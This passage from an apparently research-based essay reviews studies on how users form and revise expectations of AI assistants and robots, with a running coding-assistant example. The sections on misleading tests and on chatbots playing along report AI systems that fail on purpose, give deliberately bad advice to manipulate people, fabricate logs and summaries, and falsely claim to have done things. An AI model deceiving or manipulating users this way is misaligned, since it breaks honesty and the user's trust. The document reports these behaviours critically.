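Blanchard and colleagues recount that in 2024 a Canadian tribunal similarly held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on the site.

A notice tied to links works only if the user does something that triggers it. A programmer who thinks the assistant can't explain error messages won't paste one in, so she would never see a notice that appeared when she first did. The introduction should therefore cover abilities that users underestimate, while most limits can wait until they matter.

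### Limits that don't fit

No notice can list everything an agent can't do, so the designer has to choose what to include. One way is to compare the time a sentence takes to read with the average time it saves each user. Suppose a sentence takes four seconds to read. If one user in 1,000 would otherwise lose ten minutes, the sentence saves an average of 0.6 seconds per user and isn't worth including. If one in 1,000 would lose ten hours, perhaps because the assistant overwrites files she thinks it has backed up, the sentence saves an average of 36 seconds and should go in. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) similarly advises designers to consider telling people, before they start, about limits that rarely matter but can have serious effects.

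Each added sentence takes time to read and also makes more people skip the notice. On the figures above, each additional 1% of users who skip it adds 1.8 seconds to the average time lost per user. If a sentence takes four seconds to read and makes another 2% skip the whole notice, it adds nearly eight seconds in total.

A comparison can set more expectations than a list. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) points out that a metaphor can shape expectations of nearly any AI system, whatever its functions. Microsoft, for example, marketed its chatbot Xiaoice as an "empathetic ear". The coding assistant could describe itself as a well-read colleague with no internet connection and no computer to test things on. From that description, users could infer that it can't open links or run code, and probably several other things the designer never thought of.

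Comparing the assistant to a colleague also suggests that it will remember last week's conversation. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) indicates by its title that a description can change what kind of mind people think a system has. That is a lot to risk for a shorter notice. A designer who uses a comparison should test it on newcomers and add a sentence to correct anything it gets wrong.

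Even a complete notice might not suit everyone. In their book on explainable AI, Sreedharan and colleagues observe that a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a patient than to her colleagues, perhaps using more technical language with the colleagues. A general notice has only one wording, so it has to be the plain one. This hardly matters for a single sentence about links, since an expert can read the plain version as quickly as the technical one. It matters more for something like memory, where a beginner may need a paragraph and an expert only a few words.

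Notices also go out of date. If the assistant gains a browsing tool, every user who learned from the notice that it can't open links is now mistaken. They will keep pasting in passages by hand, and because that still works, they will have no sign that they can stop. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* suggests telling people when a limit no longer applies. Regular users are the ones who need to hear this, but they have stopped reading introductions, so the assistant should mention the change the next time one of them pastes in a page.

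## The case for learning from behaviour and from diagnostic actions

If a regular user keeps pasting in web pages by hand after the assistant has gained a browsing tool, she probably still thinks it can't open links. Her behaviour is evidence of this belief, even though nobody has asked her about it and she may never have put it into words.

Behaviour can be better evidence of what people expect than their answers. A programmer might say that she checks everything the assistant writes, then paste in an error from her live website two minutes after receiving the script. Asking her about links may also change what she thinks about them, whereas the assistant can learn from a message she was going to write anyway without influencing it.

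Watching the user also takes none of her time. That is why the inference in the link example did better than an unreliable question, even though the question detected twice as many mistaken users. The assistant can also keep watching for as long as she uses it, whereas users wouldn't tolerate being questioned throughout.

When ordinary behaviour reveals too little, an agent can act to bring out more. *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe* (Shu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that crosses a room by heading for the nearest gap in a wall. If the gap never moves, an observer sees the same path every time and can't tell whether the program looks for the nearest gap or repeats a fixed route. The observer can find out by removing a block from the wall, which makes the path change.

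The researchers trained observers on one version of each of four tasks, including a maze and a sorting problem, then tested them on new versions. Observers that had learned to interfere predicted the program's next move more accurately than observers that only watched or interfered at random. The researchers assumed that the program would always reveal its skills and intentions truthfully, which people may not do. They also rewarded the observer purely for provoking changes in behaviour, which would give a coding assistant a reason to keep surprising its users.

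### What people's movements reveal

People's movements around a robot can show what they expect it to do. Brooks and Szafir describe people walking past a robot arm that is putting objects into a box. Someone who is sure the arm will stay near the box can take the shortest path, while someone who thinks it might swing out will probably keep further away. Both want to get past, so the difference in their paths comes from what they expect.

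Their method works backwards from the path. For each belief $m$ that the person might hold about the robot, it calculates the value $Q(s,m,a)$ of making move $a$ in situation $s$, taking into account the distance to the goal and the risk of a collision. It then assumes that people usually, but not always, make good moves:

$$P(a \mid s,m) = \frac{e^{Q(s,m,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,m,a')}}.$$

Multiplying these probabilities over all the person's moves gives the probability of the whole path under each belief. If the beliefs were equally likely at the start, the one that makes the path most probable is the best guess. A coding assistant could similarly compare how likely a message is from someone who thinks the assistant can open links and from someone who knows it can't.

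Brooks and Szafir tested this with 102 people who played an online game in which they had to move past a simulated robot without touching it. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for the square where the player had started, or chased the player. Before each set of trials, the researchers told players which strategy the robot would use, gave them a practice round, and checked that they had understood. The researchers used data from ten players to adjust the method and data from the other 92 to test it.

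The method identified the player's belief from the path 45.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The right answer was among its top two 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In most errors, the method confused the robot that stood still with the one heading for a fixed square, or the random robot with the one that chased. Players could safely pass close to the first two but not the other two, so their paths mostly showed whether they thought the robot was safe to approach. A method that always got this right and then guessed between the two remaining beliefs would identify the exact belief 50% of the time.

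A robot that only has to avoid alarming people may need no more information than whether someone thinks it is safe to approach. The coding assistant may need more information about the programmer's beliefs. If she tests every script before using it, she might think the assistant never read her link, that it can't run code, or that it makes too many mistakes in general. Each of these beliefs would lead her to test the scripts, but each needs a different correction.

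Inference was also easier in the experiment than it would be with a new user. The player always held one of the four beliefs the method chose among, and the method assumed that this belief wouldn't change during the trial. A newcomer may hold a belief that isn't on the designer's list, and may change it while the agent is still collecting evidence. Brooks and Szafir had also hoped that accounting for players' beliefs would help the method predict which of three squares they were heading for, but it made no clear difference.

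### What people's wording reveals

The coding assistant can observe only messages, not movements. In *Towards Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Interaction*, Wang, Saha and colleagues (2021) studied what students' messages revealed about their view of Jill Watson, a program that answered questions about course arrangements in an online class at Georgia Tech. They were working towards what they call *mutual theory of mind*, which *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) explains as a person and an AI system each having a theory of the other's mind and revising it as they receive feedback.

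Every two weeks, students rated how humanlike, intelligent and likeable the program was. The researchers compared each rating with the questions the student had posted since the previous survey, which gave them 551 pairs. Students whose posts contained more distinct words or longer sentences gave lower ratings on all three scales. The researchers had expected the opposite, that students who thought highly of the program would write longer and more complex questions, as people do with an intelligent listener.

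Wang and colleagues suggest that the program had trouble processing long questions, so it gave poor answers and students thought less of it. If that is right, the length of a student's question helped cause her later rating but didn't reveal what she expected when she wrote it. An agent that treated long messages as a sign of low expectations could be wrong about every newcomer who hadn't yet received a bad answer.

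The study also reports that students who wrote more readable questions gave higher ratings, but this result is hard to interpret. The index it used estimates the school grade needed to understand a text, so higher scores normally mean harder text. Unless the researchers reversed the scale, students who wrote harder questions gave the higher ratings, and an agent relying on the published conclusion would interpret a question's readability the wrong way round.

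These ratings also describe general impressions, and a student can find a program intelligent without having any idea whether it can see her grades. Her requests can reveal more. One student asked Jill Watson to predict what percentage of the class would get an A, and it replied with instructions for completing a course survey. The request suggests that the student either thought the program could make such predictions or wanted to see what it would do, and counting the words in the request would not show this.

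Language models can use the content of a message. *BASIS* tests how well they infer a user's false belief from a conversation, although the beliefs are about the task rather than the agent. In one case, a user asks the agent to reinstall a Python package that is already installed.

The benchmark has 390 cases, each with a ten-turn conversation. Averaged over the four subject areas, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.6 at identifying the user's belief when given only the opening request and what the user had observed, 65.9 with the first five turns added, and 69.1 with all ten. Most of the improvement came from the first five turns, but more conversation didn't always help. In cases involving cultural misunderstandings, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 71.2 to 66.8 after five turns, then rose to 72.4 after ten.

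This is encouraging for agents that see the same user repeatedly, but a programmer with a single question may never reach a fifth turn. Language models also wrote the conversations, and the researchers kept only cases that passed a quality check, which included whether a reader could infer the answer, while real users have no reason to leave such clear evidence.

An agent may also fail to use a belief that it could infer. GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions scored 13 points higher on average when the prompt told it to work out the user's beliefs and background and use them in its answer. But acting on a wrong inference can make an agent's answers worse. When the researchers gave models descriptions of users from unrelated cases, the solutions were worse on average than when the models had no description.

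Users may also object to an agent that tracks their beliefs without telling them. *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (2024), which explores such agents through fictional scenarios, suggests that users may need a sign that the agent has a model of them and has learned something new. But a programmer who sees the message "I've noted that you may think I can open links" will no longer behave as she would if she were unobserved.

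### Planning around a belief the agent can't see

An agent choosing revealing actions needs a way to weigh what it might learn against what it might disrupt. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is a mathematical model of decisions in which something important is hidden. It specifies the possible hidden states, the available actions, how each action may change the state, what the agent may observe afterwards, and how good each outcome is. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

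Here, the hidden state is what the user believes about the agent. The agent assigns a probability to each possible belief $u$. After it takes action $a$ and sees reaction $o$, the new probability that the user holds belief $u'$ is

$$P_{\text{new}}(u') \propto P(o \mid u',a)\,\sum_u P(u' \mid u,a)\,P(u).$$

The sum accounts for how the action may have changed her belief, and the factor in front of it accounts for what her reaction reveals.

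Suppose 20% of new users think the coding assistant can open links. It writes a script without mentioning the link it was sent, which leads one in ten of the other users to believe it read the page. Now 28% of users are mistaken, before anyone has replied. The programmer then asks why the script ignores the second example on the page. If 30% of mistaken users would ask this but only 2% of the others would, the probability that she is mistaken rises to about 85%. She may have held this belief from the start, or the assistant may have caused it by not mentioning the link.

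The agent chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, including rewards from later tasks. A diagnostic action needs no special bonus, because those later rewards already include the value of the information it provides. Finding the best policy exactly is usually impractical, but approximate methods can handle large problems.

### Bottles before the wine glass

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built such a model for a robot arm that clears a table with a person's help. The table holds three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reaches for something, the person can let it continue or step in and take the object. The hidden state is the person's trust in the robot, on a scale from 1 to 7.

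The researchers estimated how trust changes from the responses of 222 people who watched videos of the robot, decided when to step in, and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, and people who trusted it most lost the most trust after a failure. The probability that someone lets the robot continue depends on her confidence $c$ that it will succeed, which rises with trust, and on the rewards for success and failure, $r_S$ and $r_F$:

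$$P(\text{lets it continue}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[c\,r_S+(1-c)\,r_F]}}.$$

The first two columns of figures below are the rewards in the study. The last two give the formula's results for someone who is 50% sure the robot will succeed and someone who is 90% sure. If the person steps in, the reward is zero.

| Object | Reward if the robot succeeds | Reward if it fails | Lets it continue if 50% sure | Lets it continue if 90% sure |
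|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 62% | 71% |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 27% | 80% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 5% | 86% |

A person who lets the robot take a bottle reveals little about her confidence, because dropping a sealed bottle does no harm. Her reaction to the wine glass reveals much more, but the robot can't observe it without risking the glass or an unnecessary intervention. The same problem arises with the coding assistant. Whether she checks its code is much better evidence of what she expects when the code could delete her customer records than when she is about to run it on scrap data.

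Chen and colleagues compared their trust-aware robot with one that ignored changes in trust and took the objects in order of reward, starting with the glass. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. Neither robot failed in these experiments, so every intervention was unnecessary. With 201 online participants, the trust-aware robot earned a significantly higher total reward, and people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. With a real robot and 20 participants, ten for each version, nobody stopped the trust-aware robot from taking the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass.

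Those large reductions are better evidence for showing people what a robot can do than for finding out what they expect. The robot never saw the participants' trust ratings and inferred their trust from its own model. That inference may have been unnecessary, since a robot that always took the bottles first would show everyone the same easy successes, but the researchers didn't test one. Modelling trust also predicted when people would step in only slightly better than ignoring it did.

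The robot used diagnostic actions more clearly in a simulation where it had a 90% chance of dropping the glass. People who trusted it too much would let it try. The robot therefore reached for the can first, to see whether the simulated person would step in. The can was a good choice because reaching for it revealed almost as much about the person's trust as reaching for the glass, and the robot could lift it reliably.

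If the person stepped in, the robot inferred that her trust was already low. If she didn't, it deliberately failed to pick up the bottles, so that she would lose trust and take the glass herself. This policy earned an average reward of −1.36 over 10,000 simulated runs, compared with −1.65 for a policy designed to maximise trust. The researchers had cut the reward for clearing a bottle from 1 to 0.3, so failing on purpose lost little reward. They did not test the deliberate failures on people.

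### Counts in place of trust

A single trust score can't show that a user overestimates one ability and underestimates another. If the programmer wrongly thinks the assistant can open links but can't explain errors, she needs two corrections in opposite directions. In *Getting to Know One Another*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020) present a model that keeps a separate estimate for each of a robot's abilities, called the TICC-POMDP, for "Trust-Intent-Capability-Calibration".

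The model represents a person's belief about each action as a count of successes and a count of failures. Her estimate of the robot's chance of success is the success count divided by the total. Suppose both counts start at one, so she gives the robot a 50% chance of picking up a small sweet. After two failures the counts are one and three, and her estimate falls to 25%. Larger starting counts would represent a more settled belief, which the same two failures would change less.

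The robot knows its real abilities, so it can compare them with this estimate. It receives an extra reward for the overlap between what she expects and what is true. If $\hat{c}$ is the chance she gives it and $c^*$ is its real chance, the overlap is

$$\min(\hat{c},c^*) + \min(1-\hat{c},\,1-c^*).$$

For a robot that can never pick up a sweet, the two failures raise the overlap from 0.5 to 0.75. Instead of dropping a sweet, the robot can hover above the sweets to show that it can't pick them up, and the model counts this gesture as a failure. The extra reward makes the gesture worthwhile even when it doesn't help with the current task, because she will use what she has learned in later ones.

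The counts are based on what the robot has shown her, on the assumption that she noticed it and drew the right conclusion. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this is like assuming that everyone's trust changes by the same rule. If she thinks the hovering robot is waiting for her permission, the model will record an improvement in her understanding that hasn't happened.

Lee and colleagues tested the method with 28 people, 14 for each of two versions of the robot. Each person worked with a real Fetch robot to collect the items on a shopping list that only the person could see. The robot couldn't pick up sweets, and the person couldn't pick up a corrosive cleaning agent. Half of the yellow cups were faulty, and the robot was better than the person at choosing good ones. Neither started with information about the other's abilities. They completed five rounds. In each round they had six turns each,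 too few for the person to collect everything alone.

The researchers excluded four participants who said the robot was worse than they were at picking up the cleaning agent, even though the participants couldn't pick it up at all. Among the rest, the TICC-POMDP robot earned a higher average task reward over the last three rounds ($p = 0.002$), although only one of those rounds, round four, showed a significant difference by itself. Its partners also reported more trust in it ($p = 0.037$). There was no significant difference in how much participants thought the robot trusted them, understood their abilities, or could work out their intentions.

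The trust result is fragile because it was one of four survey comparisons and would not have passed the stricter threshold that the researchers applied to the rewards to allow for multiple tests. The higher reward is better supported, but its cause is unclear because the better robot had two advantages. It tracked what people believed about it, and it learned what they could do themselves. The comparison robot tried to infer what was on the list, but it had no model of anyone's abilities and no extra reward for correcting beliefs.

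The second advantage might explain the whole difference. If a robot doesn't know that its partner can't pick up the cleaning agent, it may conclude from her choices that the item isn't on the list. In simulations, where the researchers looked only at the robot's knowledge of the person's abilities, the TICC-POMDP robot was better at learning the simulated person's intention and earned higher rewards. To find out whether tracking users' beliefs helps, they would need to compare the TICC-POMDP robot with one that models the person's abilities in the same way but ignores her beliefs about the robot's abilities.

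None of these studies shows that people's behaviour reveals their expectations better than their answers do. Brooks and Szafir told people what to expect, and Wang and colleagues treated survey answers as the truth and tried to predict them from language. A fair test would ask newcomers what they expect, separately observe their behaviour, and see which method better predicts their later mistakes.

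### Tests that mislead

Some diagnostic actions work by giving the user false evidence. When Chen and colleagues' simulated robot deliberately drops a bottle, the person wrongly concludes that it is bad at picking up bottles. This false belief leads her to make the right decision about the glass. But if she clears the table with the robot again, she may take the bottles herself unnecessarily, when she could have helped with other objects.

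Chen and colleagues note that their robot arm couldn't speak, so it couldn't tell anyone about its problem with wine glasses. A coding assistant can tell the programmer which part of a script it is unsure about, so it doesn't need to insert an obvious bug to make her check the rest more carefully.

Withholding help can mislead her too. To find out whether she expects tests with her code, the assistant could leave them out and wait for her to complain. If she says nothing, she may not have wanted them, or she may have concluded that it can't write them. If she concluded that it can't, she may never ask for tests again, and the assistant won't be able to tell from her later behaviour that it lowered her expectations.

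Lee and colleagues' gesture is different because the robot really can't pick up the sweets. Their extra reward also discourages false demonstrations, since a faked failure would make the person's belief less accurate, but a large enough gain on the task could still outweigh the penalty.

A robot can learn to manipulate people even without an explicit option to fail. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) describes a simulated robot that advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear before searching a series of buildings. In one version, the robot assumed that a person with little trust in it would do the opposite of what it said. It was rewarded only for the success of the mission, and it deliberately gave such a person bad advice so that she would reject it and do the right thing. It also preferred to lower her trust further, because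 that made her reactions more predictable.

The harm was greater when this assumption was wrong. In one set of simulations, trust started low and the person ignored the robot's advice and used her own judgement. When the robot expected her to do the opposite of what it advised, the mission score averaged −809 and her final trust was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it expected her to use her own judgement, the score averaged −711 and her final trust was 0.48.

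Adding a reward for advice that turned out to be right largely stopped the manipulation, but not at the last building, where the robot had no future trust to gain. This is a particular problem with new users, because an agent that expects someone to leave after one question has little to lose by misleading them. A designer should therefore rule out deceptive tests directly rather than rely on the agent's interest in a long relationship.

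### A harmless test for the link

A diagnostic action is easier to defend if it is worth taking regardless of what the user believes and doesn't give her false evidence. For the link, the coding assistant can use a request it would have to make anyway.

Suppose the programmer's script reads dates from a file, and the assistant needs the documentation to get that part right. The assistant fixes everything else first, then writes, "The rest is done. Please send me the documentation on dates that you want me to follow."

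If the user knows that the assistant can't open links, she will probably paste the text. If she thinks it can, she may send a more specific link or reply that the information is on the page she already sent. The assistant then immediately tells her that it can't and asks for the text. Its first request doesn't mention this limit, because her reply would then no longer show what she had believed.

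Her reaction comes too late to change the request, but it can help with the next decision. If users who are wrong about links are usually also wrong about running code and memory, the assistant can use such reactions to decide who needs the six-minute introduction to all three.

The earlier calculation can show how much this would save. Take the same figures as before, with 20% of users mistaken, a notice that costs 6 and a persistence of 0.5. Suppose 70% of mistaken users respond with a link or point back to the page, as do 5% of the others, and that doing so wastes a minute. A response of this kind raises the probability that a user is mistaken from 20% to 78%, while pasted text lowers it to about 7%. If the assistant gives the introduction only to the first group, the average cost is

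$$0.18 \times 1 + 0.18 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 20 \approx 2.5.$$

The first term is the minute wasted on the 18% who don't paste the text, the second is their introduction, and the third is the loss to mistaken users whom the test misses. The corresponding totals are 4 for the default, 3.4 for the passive inference and 2.2 for a question that everyone answers truthfully. The test's total slightly overstates its loss, because the assistant has the text in front of it and can get the current script right even for users the test misses.

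The response rates are invented, but the test doesn't have to be very accurate. If the rate of false alarms stays the same, the test beats the default when it catches more than about 11% of mistaken users, and it beats the passive inference when it catches more than about 34%.

It will still miss some people. A programmer who thinks browsing is switched off will paste the text, but one who thinks the assistant reads every link may also paste it because that seems the quickest way to answer. When the assistant returns the script, it can add, "I based the date handling on the passage you pasted." This is true and useful to everyone, and it may prompt a mistaken user to ask about the rest of the page.

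The test is harmless only if the assistant needs the passage. If it already knows the library well enough to write the script, the request makes every user look up text just for the test, and the assistant might as well ask them what they expected.

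## How long a wrong expectation lasts

Suppose the coding assistant doesn't ask the programmer about her link or test what she expects. It writes the script from what it learned in training, and she assumes that it followed the page. If she learns from the first bad result that the assistant can't open links, she loses only ten minutes. If she instead has a 90% chance of still believing it can after each task, she loses an average of 100 minutes before she finds out.

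Much of the disagreement between the policies is about whether ordinary use soon corrects most wrong expectations. If it does, acting on a default makes sense; otherwise, an early notice or question is worthwhile. The closest evidence comes from an experiment that misdescribed language models to the people using them, and from chat logs in which some users came back with the same impossible request.

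### Three tasks with a misdescribed model

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people in the US one of six language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Participants first saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw a page about the model they were about to use, another third (the *oversold* group) saw one about a stronger model from the same company, and the rest (the *undersold* group) saw one about a weaker model. Everyone then used their assigned model to recreate an image, write to an employer about a sales job, and invent funny acronyms.

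Before the tasks, the oversold group rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, the group with an accurate page at 5.33, and the undersold group at 4.79. Afterwards the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised its own, and people whose page was further from the truth revised their ratings more. The gap between the groups narrowed but, according to the paper, didn't fully close.

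The paper gives no average ratings after use, so it is unclear how much of the gap was left. The remaining difference could be due to chance, because the appendix compares the groups' ratings only before use. The paper's description of the procedure also puts the first ratings before the page, but the rest of the paper is written as if the page came first. The description is probably a mistake, because the page couldn't have caused the initial gap if users saw it after giving those ratings.

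But even a gap of zero wouldn't have meant that use had fully corrected people's impressions. The researchers couldn't oversell the strongest models or undersell the weakest, so two-thirds of the oversold group had the weakest model in its family, and two-thirds of the undersold group had the strongest. With accurate impressions, the undersold group should have ended up with the higher ratings.

In the earlier example with the unreliable question, the designer's best choice would depend on how much of the gap remained. If a tenth of it survived the three tasks, the persistence $r$ would be about 0.46 per task, and acting on the default would be best. If half survived, $r$ would be just under 0.8, and telling everyone would be best. This is only a rough guide, because an opinion of a model's intelligence can fade gradually, whereas the programmer either expects the assistant to open her link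 or doesn't.

Participants in the study raised their ratings of the model when it exceeded their expectations and lowered them when it fell short. The quality of what they produced with it didn't predict the change. On this evidence, a programmer revises her opinion of the assistant when a script surprises her, but not when a wrong script looks the way she expected. The quality scores were noisy, though, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of quality. GPT-5 assigned the scores, and their correlation with human ratings was only 0.30, about the same as the correlation between one human rater and another.

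The groups also worked differently, mainly on the acronyms. Oversold participants sent more messages, which were shorter and closer together, while undersold participants wrote fewer, longer ones and treated the model more as a collaborator. The page had no significant effect on the quality of the results after controlling for the model's strength.

The acronym task came last, so this could mean the page was still influencing people after two tasks. But it could also be because the oversold group had the weaker models, and people keep re-prompting when a model does badly. The acronym task was also the most open-ended of the three, so Morabito and colleagues can't say whether the effect was larger because of the task or because it built up over time.

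Frequent chatbot users weren't noticeably less affected by the page than infrequent users, or noticeably quicker to revise their ratings. A sample of 162 could miss a moderate difference, but the result gives a designer no reason to assume that experience with chatbots protects users from a wrong description of a new one.

All of this happened within a single session. By the following week, a programmer might forget the vendor's claims, or remember them and forget the disappointing script.

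### The same impossible request again

WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, includes a scrambled version of each user's internet address. O'Brien and colleagues used these addresses to see whether people who had asked for something the chatbot couldn't do asked for it again in another conversation. The table shows their results for the four most common kinds of request, and how often the chatbot explicitly said it couldn't do something.

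| What the request presupposed | Addresses | Repeated in another conversation | Conversations with an explicit refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening links or other online resources | 144 | 18% | 25.3% |
| Running code | 70 | 10% | 35.7% |
| Calculating like a calculator | 77 | 9% | 25.9% |
| Producing images or other non-text output | 62 | 0% | 62.9% |

The differences in repetition remained after the researchers allowed for how many conversations each address had in the logs.

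People seem to learn from failures they can see. A text-only chatbot can hardly fake a picture, so it has to refuse or offer something like a link to an image that doesn't load. But it can easily produce a plausible summary of a page it has never read, and the user may go on pasting links for months.

The figures for calculations don't fit this explanation as well. The chatbot refused calculations about as rarely as links, but people repeated them only half as often. The refusal rates also aren't quite comparable, because for every kind of request in the table except links, the researchers left out users who seemed content with a Python program instead of the result they asked for. This makes refusals look more common in the remaining conversations.

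Another explanation from O'Brien and colleagues is that disappointed users leave. Someone who wants a picture and gets a refusal may go to an image generator and never return, while someone who gets a made-up summary has a reason to come back. In that case the zero in the table doesn't show whether anyone learned. A better test would look only at people who had pasted links and later returned for any reason, and compare those who got a refusal with those who got a made-up answer. The published analysis compares kinds of request instead.

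How many people leave will depend on whether they can. WildChat's users had come to a free chatbot and could easily go elsewhere. The graduate students whom Viana and colleagues interviewed kept using language models they distrusted, partly because they feared falling behind colleagues who used them. Similarly, a programmer whose employer provides the coding assistant will probably keep using it after a visible failure. This gives her a chance to learn from the failure, but her continued use doesn't show that the assistant met her expectations.

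The 18% isn't an estimate of $r$, because the other 82% include people who never came back and people who came back but had no link to paste, as well as people who learned that the chatbot couldn't open links. If only 52 of the 144 addresses had another occasion to paste a link, half of those did so. The count misses repeats that the researchers' screening didn't flag. They also removed near-identical conversations from the same address, and nearly all of those that contained an impossible request involved links.

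Other features of the data could make persistence look higher than it is. Several people can share an address. A repeated request is also only indirect evidence that a belief has persisted. If a programmer pastes a link and gets a script that works, she has a good reason to paste a link next time, whatever she thinks the assistant did with it. The assistant may be able to identify the library from the URL alone.

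The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without tools, whereas many current assistants can open links and run code. Their users will be wrong about other things, such as which files the assistant can access or whether it has tested its work. The percentages therefore can't be applied to a current product, but it will likely still matter whether users can see a failure or the assistant's answer can hide it.

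### The few who keep repeating a mistake

Of the addresses that made a link request, 26 (18%) did so in more than one conversation. These 26 averaged about four such conversations each and accounted for nearly half of the total. If the chance of another was constant after the second conversation, it would have to be about two in three to produce that average. Some of these addresses probably belonged to heavy users or were shared by groups, but some may have belonged to people who were slow to learn.

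Differences between users affect the calculation, which gave every mistaken user the same persistence. Suppose half of them learn from their first failure ($r = 0$) and half hardly learn ($r = 0.9$). Their average persistence is 0.45, which the formula converts to a loss of about 18 minutes per user. But the fast learners lose 10 minutes each and the slow learners 100, so the true average is 55 minutes.

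The error is large enough to change the best policy. The table uses the earlier figures, in which 20% of users are mistaken and the penalty is 6 for a notice and 1 for a question. The question detects 60% of mistaken users and wrongly flags 20% of the others.

| Minutes lost per new user | Act on the default | Ask | Tell everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the average persistence | **3.6** | 4.1 | 6 |
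| Counting fast and slow learners separately | 11 | 7.1 | **6** |

About half of the newcomers who start with a wrong expectation correct it within a task or two, and most of the harm comes later, to those who don't. A designer who watched a sample of newcomers for only that long would miss this harm, and might reasonably conclude that people correct their wrong expectations by using the agent.

### First impressions and early errors

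A new user's expectations can also come from the first few things an agent does. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 116 people the same 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, with the same names, supposedly chosen by a program. Nineteen of the names were right, and some people saw all of these first, while others saw all the wrong ones first. The researchers recruited both novices and people with at least a year of university courses in entomology. They chose the subject because novices could spot some of the errors, while experts should do much better.

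Participants rated their trust in the program after every five photographs. Experts who saw the wrong names first trusted it less on average than any other group, even though its later answers were all correct. Experts who saw the correct names first changed their ratings the most, lowering their trust as the errors appeared. Novices tended to trust the program too much because they couldn't tell when it was wrong.

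In the coding assistant example, an expert who knows the library will notice if a script calls a function that the current version no longer has. Someone who pasted the link because she doesn't know the library probably won't, even though she most needs the assistant to follow the page.

The experts who saw errors first weren't necessarily mistaken to have low trust in the program, since it was wrong more than half the time. The order was also extreme, with every error at one end. But participants had to look at all 40 photographs. A programmer who gives up on the assistant after a few bad scripts never sees the good ones, so her low opinion could last longer than the experts' did.

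*Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) followed 201 people over three sessions in a week. In each session, participants looked for homes for two imaginary tenants, and only one of the twelve homes on offer met all of a tenant's requirements. They could search by hand or ask a system for a suggestion. Whether the suggestion was right depended on the session and the participant's group.

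Trust changed slowly from session to session, and the first session strongly influenced it. But when consistently good advice followed a bad first session, trust recovered and even rose significantly. Unlike the novices in the insect study, participants could check a suggestion by opening the details of the home, so both the early errors and the later improvement were easy to see.

Both studies measured general trust, which people may revise more gradually than a belief about a single ability. The programmer can learn from one clear sentence that the assistant doesn't open links, but she needs more than that to know how far to trust its code.

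### Failures that leave no trace

An agent that acts on defaults needs a sign that something has gone wrong before it can repair anything. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, examined 100,000 WildChat conversations and found that in 79% of the chatbot's failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. When they replaced the original replies with ones from three current models, there were far fewer failures, but the vast majority were still invisible in this sense. The users never saw the new replies, so the second result is weaker evidence of how people would react to them.

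Suppose the same 79% applied to mistakes about links, the assistant corrected every user who complained, and nobody else learned anything. The persistence would then be 0.79. Using the earlier figures, the default would take 9.5 minutes per new user, compared with 6 for telling everyone and 2.2 for asking a question that users answer truthfully.

That is a pessimistic estimate, because a user can notice a failure without mentioning it. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) describes Potts and Sudhof's types of invisible failure. In one, the confidence trap, the user accepts a wrong answer that the AI system stated confidently. In another, the user stops replying. Both appear as silence in the logs. But a programmer who accepts the script still thinks the assistant read her page, and the assistant can't repair the mistake. One who stops replying may have worked out that it didn't read the page,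 though the assistant may not get the chance to apologise.

### When the assistant plays along

A user may keep a wrong expectation even after she sees and reports a failure. In one conversation that O'Brien and colleagues describe, a user asked a chatbot for a program to analyse a weather dataset and gave only the dataset's web address. The chatbot guessed the column names, and the program crashed. When the user pasted in the error, the chatbot replied that the columns didn't seem to exist and advised checking that the dataset had loaded correctly, which pointed to the wrong cause. It didn't mention that it had made the names up.

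A chatbot can also undo a correction it has already given. One user kept asking to see the contents of a log file. The chatbot first said that it had no access to such a file and that the file path was only a placeholder from its own example, but after several more requests it produced an invented log. Another user asked it to set a reminder to phone someone, and it said it had.

Some users asked the chatbot what it could do, but it sometimes claimed abilities it lacked. O'Brien and colleagues point out that users who know this have reason to doubt its refusals too. They recommend stating a product's abilities outside the conversation.

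Users can explain away a failure without any help from the assistant. Viana and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who see a machine as a social actor that sometimes makes mistakes forgive errors that would otherwise make them reconsider its reliability. For example, a programmer who thinks the assistant misread a page this time still believes it can read pages.

### Mistakes that rarely matter

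A user with a wrong expectation sometimes sees no failure because the assistant's answers are correct. Language models can often predict the output of a few lines of simple Python, so someone who wrongly thinks the assistant runs her code may keep getting right answers until she gives it something harder. O'Brien and colleagues ask how long such a misunderstanding can last, but they can't tell from their logs.

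It might seem that a mistake which rarely does harm is a minor one. Suppose it does harm in a share $h$ of tasks, each time costing the user $L$, and that each harm has a probability $c$ of teaching her the truth. She learns nothing from the other tasks. Her average loss per task is $hL$, and her persistence is $1 - hc$, so her expected total loss is

$$\frac{hL}{1-(1-hc)} = \frac{hL}{hc} = \frac{L}{c}.$$

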